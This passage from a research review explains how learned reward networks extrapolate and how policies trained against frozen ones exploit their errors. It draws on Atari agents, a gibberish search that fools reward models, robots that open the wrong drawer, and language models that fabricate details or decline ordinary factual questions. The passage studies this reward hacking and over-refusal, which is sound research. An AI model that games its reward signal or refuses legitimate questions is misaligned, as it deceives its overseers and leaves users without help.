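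They also report two exceptions. In the first, they altered digits with an adversarial method, which changes an image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits were easy to distinguish from the training data, yet they produced larger features than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The second involved a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the average, but adding random specks raised them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar image can strongly activate a learned feature even when nobody has searched for such an image.

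### How both findings can be true

A single network can show both patterns. Part of the theory in Kang and colleagues uses a ReLU network with no biases except a final one, *b*. If *g*(*x*) is the output before adding that bias, multiplying the input by a positive number *t* gives

$$f(tx) = t\,g(x) + b.$$

Suppose *b* = 1, a familiar image has *g* = 5, and an unfamiliar one has *g* = 0.05. The outputs are 6 and 1.05, so the unfamiliar image's output is close to the constant *b*. But multiplying all of that image's pixel values by 100 also raises its output to 6, and larger factors raise it further. Kang and colleagues studied how *g* shrinks when an input's content changes but its size stays within normal limits. Xu and colleagues studied what happens as the scaling factor *t* grows, as did Hein and colleagues in their theorem.

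A reward network's output in a new state should therefore depend on how that state differs from the training data. If a joint speed is ten times higher than any in the data, the network will probably extrapolate linearly, because it has already learned to use that input. Changing only the speed moves the state along a line that may not pass through the origin. A ReLU network still eventually becomes linear along such a line, but the proof of the *O*(1/*t*) rate does not cover lines that miss the origin. A camera image of an unfamiliar room has pixel values in the usual range but may match few learned features, so a score near the constant is more likely. If a robot moves unusually fast through an unfamiliar room, the network could show a mixture of both behaviors.

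The number of input dimensions probably matters too. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that for infinitely wide ReLU networks without normalization, there is always some training set that makes the expected output grow without limit. Their construction needs training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions. In very high dimensions, most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, so such a dataset is unlikely to arise by chance. They suggest that this, together with a kernel that is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, helps explain what Kang and colleagues observed.

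Architecture also affects how a network extrapolates. *Layer normalization* rescales the values in a layer so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ziomek and colleagues proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the expected output bounded for every possible input. In their experiments, small networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. When they trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones, normalization raised R² from 0.31 to 0.50. The bound depends on the training data and can be loose, and the researchers do not claim that bounded extrapolations are correct.

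Unlimited growth in the output is a greater concern with a small reward network that reads raw speeds and distances than with a typical language reward model. Language models usually contain many normalization layers, and their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up the way a speed or distance can. A text can still be unfamiliar in other ways, and its score can be badly wrong without being extremely large.

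Another reason for the apparent conflict is that typical inputs differ from the worst ones. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.1% on real digits and 46.3% on noise images. Their other three classifiers were also less confident on noise than on real images, which fits the findings of Kang and colleagues. Hein and colleagues then searched for small changes to the noise that would raise the confidence, with each pixel changing by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose to 100%, to three decimal places, for all four classifiers, though the images still looked like noise. An average over random unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor guide to how a network behaves on an input that someone has selected for its high output.

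### Consequences for a learned reward

If the learned reward is linear outside the data, a policy can increase its reward by moving far from the data. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit of joint speed and the data stop at a speed of 5. At a speed of 50, the policy receives 4.5 more per step than at 5, or 450 more over a hundred steps. A negative slope would push the policy back toward the data. But the slope differs between directions, and a policy can gain this way if the reward rises in even one reachable direction. The spinning Reacher arm fits this pattern.

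A score near the average can also attract a policy to unfamiliar states, though it seems safer. Suppose a network learned from rewards between −10 and 0, with an average of −4. A policy that earns −7 per step gains 3 by moving to an unfamiliar state with a score of −4, even if the true reward there is −20, while a policy that earns −1 loses 3 by making the same move. Drift toward the average therefore discourages competent policies from leaving the data but encourages poor ones, including most policies at the start of training.

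The same can happen with a discriminator. If it trains on equal numbers of expert and policy samples, its optimal constant is *D* = 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69. A policy whose familiar behaviour gets *D* = 0.2 receives 0.22 per step, so an unfamiliar state with *D* = 0.5 would triple its reward. The discriminator can correct this only if it is still training.

Networks trained on pairwise comparisons have no single optimal constant output. If every clip gets the same score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each choice a 50% chance, and the loss is ln 2 per comparison whatever that score is. The network's final bias adds the same number to every reward, so it doesn't affect comparisons between equally long clips, and its gradient on them is zero. The bias then keeps its starting value unless another part of training, such as weight decay, changes it.

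If the features of unfamiliar states shrink in such a network, the score should approach a value that depends on the biases throughout the network. Nothing in the loss makes that value match the average score of familiar states, and it could be higher than most of their scores. Subtracting the average from all scores afterwards does not fix this, because it shifts every score by the same amount. This argument follows from the loss function. The experiments of Kang and colleagues do not test it, because each loss they used has a definite best constant prediction.

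### Tests on networks that predict rewards

Kang and colleagues tested whether predicted rewards drift toward their averages in a simple image-labeling task. A policy earned 1 for labeling an image correctly, −4 for labeling it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the policy abstained more often. On shifted images from four datasets, this policy earned more than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained. The method depends on having a safe action with a higher average reward than the alternatives. Each task was also a single decision, so the policy could not seek out unfamiliar images.

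In language models, the constant can come from the training examples that are unfamiliar to the model, rather than from the average of the whole dataset. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In every version, half the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The training answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge were all correct in one version and all incorrect in another. On new unfamiliar questions, the predicted reward approached 1 when those answers had been correct and 0 when they had been incorrect.

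The same researchers then trained reward models to score biographies and plot summaries, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A model trained on texts written by GPT-3.5 greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects. These texts could contain true facts that Llama 2 could not verify, so some unfamiliar examples had high rewards. A reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts avoided the overestimates, because Llama 2 made more mistakes on unfamiliar subjects and those examples mostly had low rewards. For the policy trained with the first reward model, 53% of the facts in its biographies and 54% of those in its plot summaries were true. For the policy trained with the second, the figures were 64% and 80%.

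*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured how well a learned reward model predicts preferences outside its data, using a second reward model as the true reward. Over three training runs, the learned model predicted 72% to 76% of preferences correctly when the responses were within the support of its training data, and 58% to 62% when they were not. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores outside the support still contained some information, but much less. Accuracy would drop like this if unfamiliar responses all received nearly the same score, or if their scores varied widely for the wrong reasons. The second case gives a policy much more to exploit, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

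## Why are the errors a policy finds mostly overestimates?

The claim that reward networks overestimate unfamiliar states can mean that the learned reward is too high on average across all states outside the training data, or only that it is too high in the states a policy ends up choosing. These two meanings are easy to confuse. *SR-Reward* says that neural networks tend to overestimate on unfamiliar data, and cites Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, among others. But Fujimoto and colleagues write that extrapolation error is not necessarily biased upward, and they attribute the persistent overestimates to maximization, the step in which an algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate.

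Whether a network overestimates on average depends on the network and the task. A network trained only on experts has seen mostly good behaviour, so if it gives unfamiliar states similar scores, most of those scores will be too high. *SR-Reward* found something like this in a simulated robot-hand task. Without a correction, its network scored expert trajectories almost as highly with substantial noise added. But even when a network has no such bias, a policy that maximizes its scores tends to find overestimates.

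### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a policy can choose among *n* options that all have a true reward of 0, and the network's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Overestimates and underestimates are equally common, and the average error is 0. But the policy picks the option with the highest score, so that option's error is the largest of *n* draws. On average, this error is about 1.5 for 10 options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

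Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about business decisions, in which analysts estimate the value of each alternative and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. The chosen alternative tends to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good alternatives, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It shrinks when the alternatives differ more. According to their 2007 correction, it is 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart. A policy choosing between many similar behaviours is therefore more exposed to this effect than one choosing between a clear success and a clear failure.

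If the errors average zero over equally good options and are not all zero, the largest must be an overestimate, whether or not the errors are normal or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that the largest error is at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)), where *m* is the number of options and *C* is the mean squared error. With ten options and *C* = 1, the largest error is at least 1/3.

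An optimizer finds mostly overestimates when it maximizes a reward and mostly underestimates when it minimizes a cost. Process engineers usually minimize a cost, so *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same problem as systematic underestimation. A reward network also underestimates some states, but the policy avoids them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed this for policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. An output that scores below the policy's initial average generally gains no probability, so a wrongly low score usually does no harm unless the output was one of the best available.

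Good accuracy on held-out data does not remove the curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard procedure of fitting a model of employment and then optimizing against it still predicted gains of about 60%. They also show in theory that the problem can persist even when the model is accurate and calibrated and a second model, fitted to separate data, evaluates the decisions. The two models can share a bias in regions where data are sparse, and optimization moves decisions into those regions. The same problem would apply to checking a policy with a second reward network trained on similar comparisons.

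### When the true reward varies too

Real options differ in quality, and then a high score is partly deserved. Write the learned reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* the error. If both are independent normals with mean 0, the expected true reward of an option with score *u* is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\; u.$$

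When true reward and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the selected option's expected score. If both standard deviations are 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 options has an expected score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is true reward. Selecting on true reward would have given an expected 3.2. With a million options, the expected true reward rises to 3.4, so more selection still helps. This model therefore explains why learned rewards overestimate the options selected, but it cannot produce overoptimization, in which true reward falls as selection increases.

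Correlation between truth and error can change that. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to a covariance *c* between the two. If *a* is the variance of the truth and *b* that of the error, the real fraction becomes

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}.$$

Let *a* be the variance of the true reward, *b* the variance of the error, and *c* their covariance. Selection provably keeps raising the true reward whenever *a* is larger than *b*. If the error varies more than the true reward and tends to be large where the true reward is low, the expected fraction of the score that is true reward, (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), can be negative. For example, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5 give −0.25, so an option with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of −1.

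### Heavy-tailed errors

Even independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection if extreme ones are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the score is at least 10. If both are standard normals, the chance that each exceeds 5 is about 8 in 10<sup>14</sup>, roughly ten billion times the chance that the error alone exceeds 10. High-scoring options are therefore both good and overrated. Suppose instead that the true value is still normal but the error exceeds any *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³. The error then exceeds 10 about once in a thousand cases, while the true value and the error both exceed 5 only about twice in a billion. Almost every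 option that scores above 10 does so because of a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into a theorem. It makes the following assumptions:

- The error *X* and the true reward *V* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. For large *x*, the sum of two independent draws exceeds *x* about twice as often as a single draw does.
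- The tail of *V* is lighter by more than a factor of *t*. Formally, *t*<sup>*p*</sup>·P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to 0 for some *p* > 1.

Under these conditions,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

As the required score rises, the selected options end up no better than options picked at random. A companion theorem covers independent errors whose tail falls off fast enough that P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to 0. With such errors, raising the required score increases the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

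The paper also considers a common safeguard in language-model training, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no penalty while being no better than the starting model. On rare occasions, these policies produce an enormously overrated response. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find them.

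Heavy tails may not be the main problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found distributions that looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the three tests was ambiguous. Other researchers had still measured true reward falling during training on learned rewards, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error is not independent of the true reward, as their analysis had assumed. In one of their examples, the true reward is a standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 where the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Even so, an option that scores 10 almost always has a true reward of at most 1, and selecting for higher scores does not raise that limit.

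These results are versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law *weak* when further optimization is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. The limit in Kwa and colleagues' theorem is an example of the weak form. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and the large ones occur mostly where the true reward is small. The expected true reward of the selected options falls to zero, the lowest value possible in their example.

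### Errors that add up over time

When rewards add up over many steps, a policy can also collect the same error repeatedly. Suppose each state's error is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that passes through 100 different states without regard to their scores accumulates a total error of about 10 in either direction, because most of the errors cancel. A policy that finds the most overrated of 1,000 states and stays there for 100 steps accumulates a total overestimate of about 320.

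*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a wrong reward in some states. It proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent maximizing observed reward can lose up to 1 − 1/*k* per step compared with the best policy, where *k* is the number of states whose reward might be wrong. With 100 such states, the loss can reach 0.99 per step, even if only two of the rewards are actually wrong, and further learning does not reduce it. An agent that tries to allow for wrong rewards can do just as badly, because it cannot work out from its observations which ones are wrong.

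The theorem describes a worst case and assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay in it. Everitt and colleagues note that agents can rarely stay in one state outside toy problems, but a short loop has the same effect. They cite a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. When a language reward model gives one score per response, a policy can't collect reward repeatedly in this way within a response.

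### Value functions add overestimates of their own

Many algorithms do not maximize the reward directly. They train a value function *Q*(*s*,*a*), the estimated return after action *a* in state *s*, toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where *s*′ is the next state. The maximum picks out overestimated actions, so the optimizer's curse enters every update, and the inflated value then becomes part of the target for earlier states. Van Hasselt and colleagues quote a bound from 1993 for equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With *m* actions, the target is too high by up to γε(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1). For ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.81. If fresh errors of that size entered at every step, the overestimate would build up to 81.

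In a simulation in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), zero-mean noise made the learned values settle above the optimal ones. The same noise had little effect when the target used the average over the policy's actions instead of the maximum. Van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimates in a deep network that played Atari games, and in two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimation began. The rewards came from the games themselves, so a faulty reward network did not cause these errors. The researchers considerably reduced the overestimates by using one set of weights to choose the action and another to evaluate it. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) notes that the original form of this method biases the values downward instead.

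Offline learning makes overestimation worse because the chosen action may have no data behind it. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time on identical data from a simulated one-legged robot. The first agent controlled the robot, so it could test its value estimates by acting on them. The second only learned from the recorded data and could not test its estimates. It did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable, while the first agent's stayed stable.

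If the reward network is frozen, trying an overrated action corrects the value function's estimate of how much learned reward the action brings, but the reward network still returns the same wrong score on every visit. Better value estimates can therefore make the policy collect a mistaken reward more reliably.

### Correlated errors, limited reach and low scores

When errors are positively correlated, selection finds smaller overestimates than the figures for independent errors suggest. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal errors falls from 3.2 to 1.0. A network's errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated, so a thousand similar states may provide only a few effectively independent errors.

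Correlation can also make large errors easier to reach, as with the learned reward that rose with joint speed in Reacher. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that, even with layer normalization, the actions with the highest estimated values almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range, well beyond typical actions in the data. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a loop in value networks in which raising the value of nearby actions also raises an overestimate, which then feeds back into the training targets.

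The effect of limited reach is easiest to work out for best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. If the model produces a certain overrated response once in a billion samples, a batch of a thousand has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing it. Shang and colleagues prove something similar for training in a simplified setting. If the learned and true rewards differ only on outputs that are very improbable at the start, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. For this result to cover longer training, the initial probability must be exponentially smaller, so the protection weakens as training goes on.

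Staying close to the starting policy doesn't guarantee safety, because large errors may lie nearby. For example, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a revised prompt used the vocabulary an automated judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

A reward network can score most unfamiliar inputs low and still give some of them high scores that a trained policy can find. Random sampling can miss these inputs. If unfamiliar inputs score five standard deviations below familiar ones on average, even the best of a million independent samples would usually fall short of the familiar average. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a leading reward model on 800 sequences of random tokens. The sequences averaged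 −3.42, against 17.48 for answers written by GPT-5, and none beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. But language models trained to search for high-scoring gibberish produced text that averaged 33.64 in one setting and 43.78 in another.

Selection among independent samples cannot explain this. The random sequences for a given prompt varied by only about 0.6 points, judging by their highest and lowest scores, so a typical GPT-5 answer was more than 30 standard deviations above them. If the scores were normally distributed, no feasible number of random samples would have reached its score. The search succeeded because it used each score to choose where to look next, and a policy in ordinary training gets the same kind of feedback.

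## What happened when policies were trained against frozen reward networks?

Researchers have trained policies on frozen reward networks and tracked the true reward during training. In several of these experiments, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward stalled or fell. Extrapolation may be the cause, but a reward network can also misjudge behaviour that its training data covered. Distinguishing the two causes requires measuring the network's errors on both its own training data and the trained policy's behaviour, and most experiments do only part of this.

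### Comparisons collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward network kept learning about the policy's latest behaviour. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead. A program replaced the human judges and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. It judged 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and about 5,000 for each Atari game.

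Policies trained against frozen reward networks did poorly. In Pong, training the reward network on early comparisons alone sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. By contrast, when the researchers spread 700 comparisons throughout training, robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

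The researchers argue that the network captured only part of the true reward because the policy's states shifted. In Pong, the missing part was probably the reward for scoring. An untrained player often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so its clips contain plenty of information about conceding points but little about scoring them.

If so, the harmful error in Pong was that the network underestimated the reward for winning a point, one of the best available options. This is the exception that Shang and colleagues allow for. The agent did not need to find an overestimate, because a volley neither wins nor loses a point and the network may have scored it about right.

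This test is good evidence that coverage matters, because the labels had no mistakes and the two versions differed mainly in when the comparisons were made. The network may still have made errors on the early clips, since the paper does not report how well it predicted them.

### New agents trained on old Atari rewards

In a later experiment, described in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained agents and reward networks together on nine games. The agents started from recordings of human play, and each network learned from 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The researchers then froze the network from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. Because the frozen networks came from successful runs, their failures are harder to explain by a lack of good play in the data.

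Agents trained against a frozen, fully trained reward network did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing network, although a fully trained network should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

To find out why, the researchers compared learned and true rewards on the play of successful agents. The two generally agreed well when summed over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that the new agents exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, if a network gives its reward just before the player picks up a key, an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

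Training on comparisons does little to correct such mistakes because it uses only the total reward of each clip. If the network gives a reward one step too early, a 25-step clip can include the early step, the correct step or both in 26 different positions. Its total is wrong only in the two positions where it includes just one of those steps.

The frozen networks were therefore slightly wrong on familiar play, and the new agents may have made this error much larger by behaving in ways the old agents hadn't. The experiment does not show how much the original error and the new behavior each contributed. The training loss on the comparisons did not predict the failures either. It was close to its lowest possible value in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Enduro it was more than four times its lowest possible value, partly because many clips differed by only a point, yet agents learned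 to play the game well.

Agents also found exploits when the reward network kept learning, but these were temporary. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips being compared, and the new labels lowered its reward. The researchers saw exploits persist only when the network was frozen.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used language models to measure the decline precisely enough to fit curves to it. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward model, to define the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which response the gold model scored higher, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language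 model's responses against each of the trained reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

They used both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, and related the true reward to the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* for best-of-*n*. The curves use its square root, *d*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

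*R* is the average true reward, measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, with the starting policy's average set to 0. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends downward. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model.

As an illustration, take best-of-*n* sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Responses sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
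|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses therefore gives a lower true reward than choosing the best of 10. The true reward would return to its starting value at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million responses. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

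The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to make the same progress, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted the true reward against the learned reward instead, the methods looked much more alike.

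Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, while α stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, and training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

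The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be quite different. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a learned reward of 0.90 but a true reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a higher true reward than "A sponge".

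### What the shape of the curve can show

Gao and colleagues expect that responses outside the training distribution cause most of the fall. Their example is a reward model that learns from its data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Errors that tend to be large where the true reward is low could explain the fall, but independent normal errors can't.

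The experiment doesn't measure how unusual the selected responses were. In best-of-*n* sampling, all the candidates come from the starting policy, so a selected response may resemble the training responses in most ways and still be extremely rare. With reinforcement learning, the policy can also learn to write responses that the starting policy would almost never produce.

Wahi compares errors on rare and common outputs in a model small enough for exact calculation. When the overrated outputs were rare at first, selection raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowered it toward 0.10, much like the curves for language models. A policy that could change only in a limited way avoided most of this decline and ended at 0.60. But when the most overrated output was already common, a similarly limited policy at one point had a true reward of only 0.04 and a learned reward of 0.87.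 Errors on rare outputs can therefore be expected to make the true reward rise and then fall, though other errors might do so too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the amount of data limits the gain. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward was roughly proportional to

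$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. If *K* is large enough not to be the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 25%. They tested best-of-*n* sampling and a method that reweights responses by their learned reward, but not reinforcement learning.

Their theory explains the slow growth by assuming that every response has an independent reward. Comparing some responses then gives no information about the others, so a policy can do no better than choose the best response that was compared. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. Real reward models do generalize to new responses, so it is somewhat surprising that the formula fits them so well.

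Gao and colleagues also use the curves to estimate the gain from retraining the reward model instead of freezing it. They calculate that collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model after each of *k* equal stages would add β*d* ln *k* to the final true reward, provided that each new model is as good as the first and the distances covered in the stages add up to *d*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that in later experiments, retraining slowed overoptimization, but the benefit shrank with each round.

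### Robots that open the wrong drawer

The true reward can also rise while training makes a particular failure much more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a frozen network that predicts the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction. The simulator separately recorded how far each drawer moved, which gave the true outcome.

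Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Five training runs on the reward network Robometer raised the success rate by an average of 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6. A second reward network, RoboReward-8B, gave results similar to Robometer's.

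The researchers then ran the policies on a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each kind of training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on task completion. Success rose in both cases, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Robometer's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. On the starting policy's attempts, it ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

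The reward network's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, against 0.32 for all attempts, which explains why both outcomes became more common. When training includes a penalty on KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is the learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average.

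Suppose λ = 0.5 and every attempt receives the average score for its type. Failures other than wrong-drawer ones then score about 0.18. Successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though successes score higher, because both score much higher than the failures they replace.

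Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. They predicted from the starting policy's attempts that training would make wrong-cube stacks more common in one of three arrangements. Those stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Across nine studies, they used the same check to predict correctly whether the learned reward would increase wrong-object failures, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

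With stronger optimization, the true reward fell as well. In a simpler version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In two of these runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53, while Robometer's average score more than doubled. The starting policies already failed this way in 13% to 22% of attempts, so the fall in true reward does not prove that the policy found Robometer's errors on rare behaviour.

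These experiments show that a policy can exploit a reward network without reaching new states, because Robometer overrated wrong-drawer attempts before policy training began. They do not show whether such attempts were outside Robometer's training data. In a further test, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer even when the instruction named the upper one, which suggests that the named drawer had little effect on its scores.

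The researchers confirmed the cause by changing the images. After each attempt, they returned the objects not named in the instruction to their original positions in the simulator, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

### A plateau in language models

The true reward levelled off in a recent experiment on language models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used the average score of two reward models with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained a small Qwen language model and a small Llama one against a learned reward model from each family. The learned reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers ran each of the four combinations three times for 600 steps, with a small penalty on KL divergence.

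By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in true reward. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. But true reward never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and true reward did fall more in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their main experiments. When they tested one, its effect on true reward was similar to that of stopping training early.

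Recent models don't always plateau. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best true score on a harder set of questions around step 240. The score then declined while the learned reward kept rising. That reward came from grading against written criteria, so the pattern isn't limited to trained reward networks.

A policy's behaviour can also change greatly while its true reward levels off. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The starting models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. After training on the Qwen-based reward model, the policies invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. After training on the Llama-based one, they did so in 17% and 30%, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

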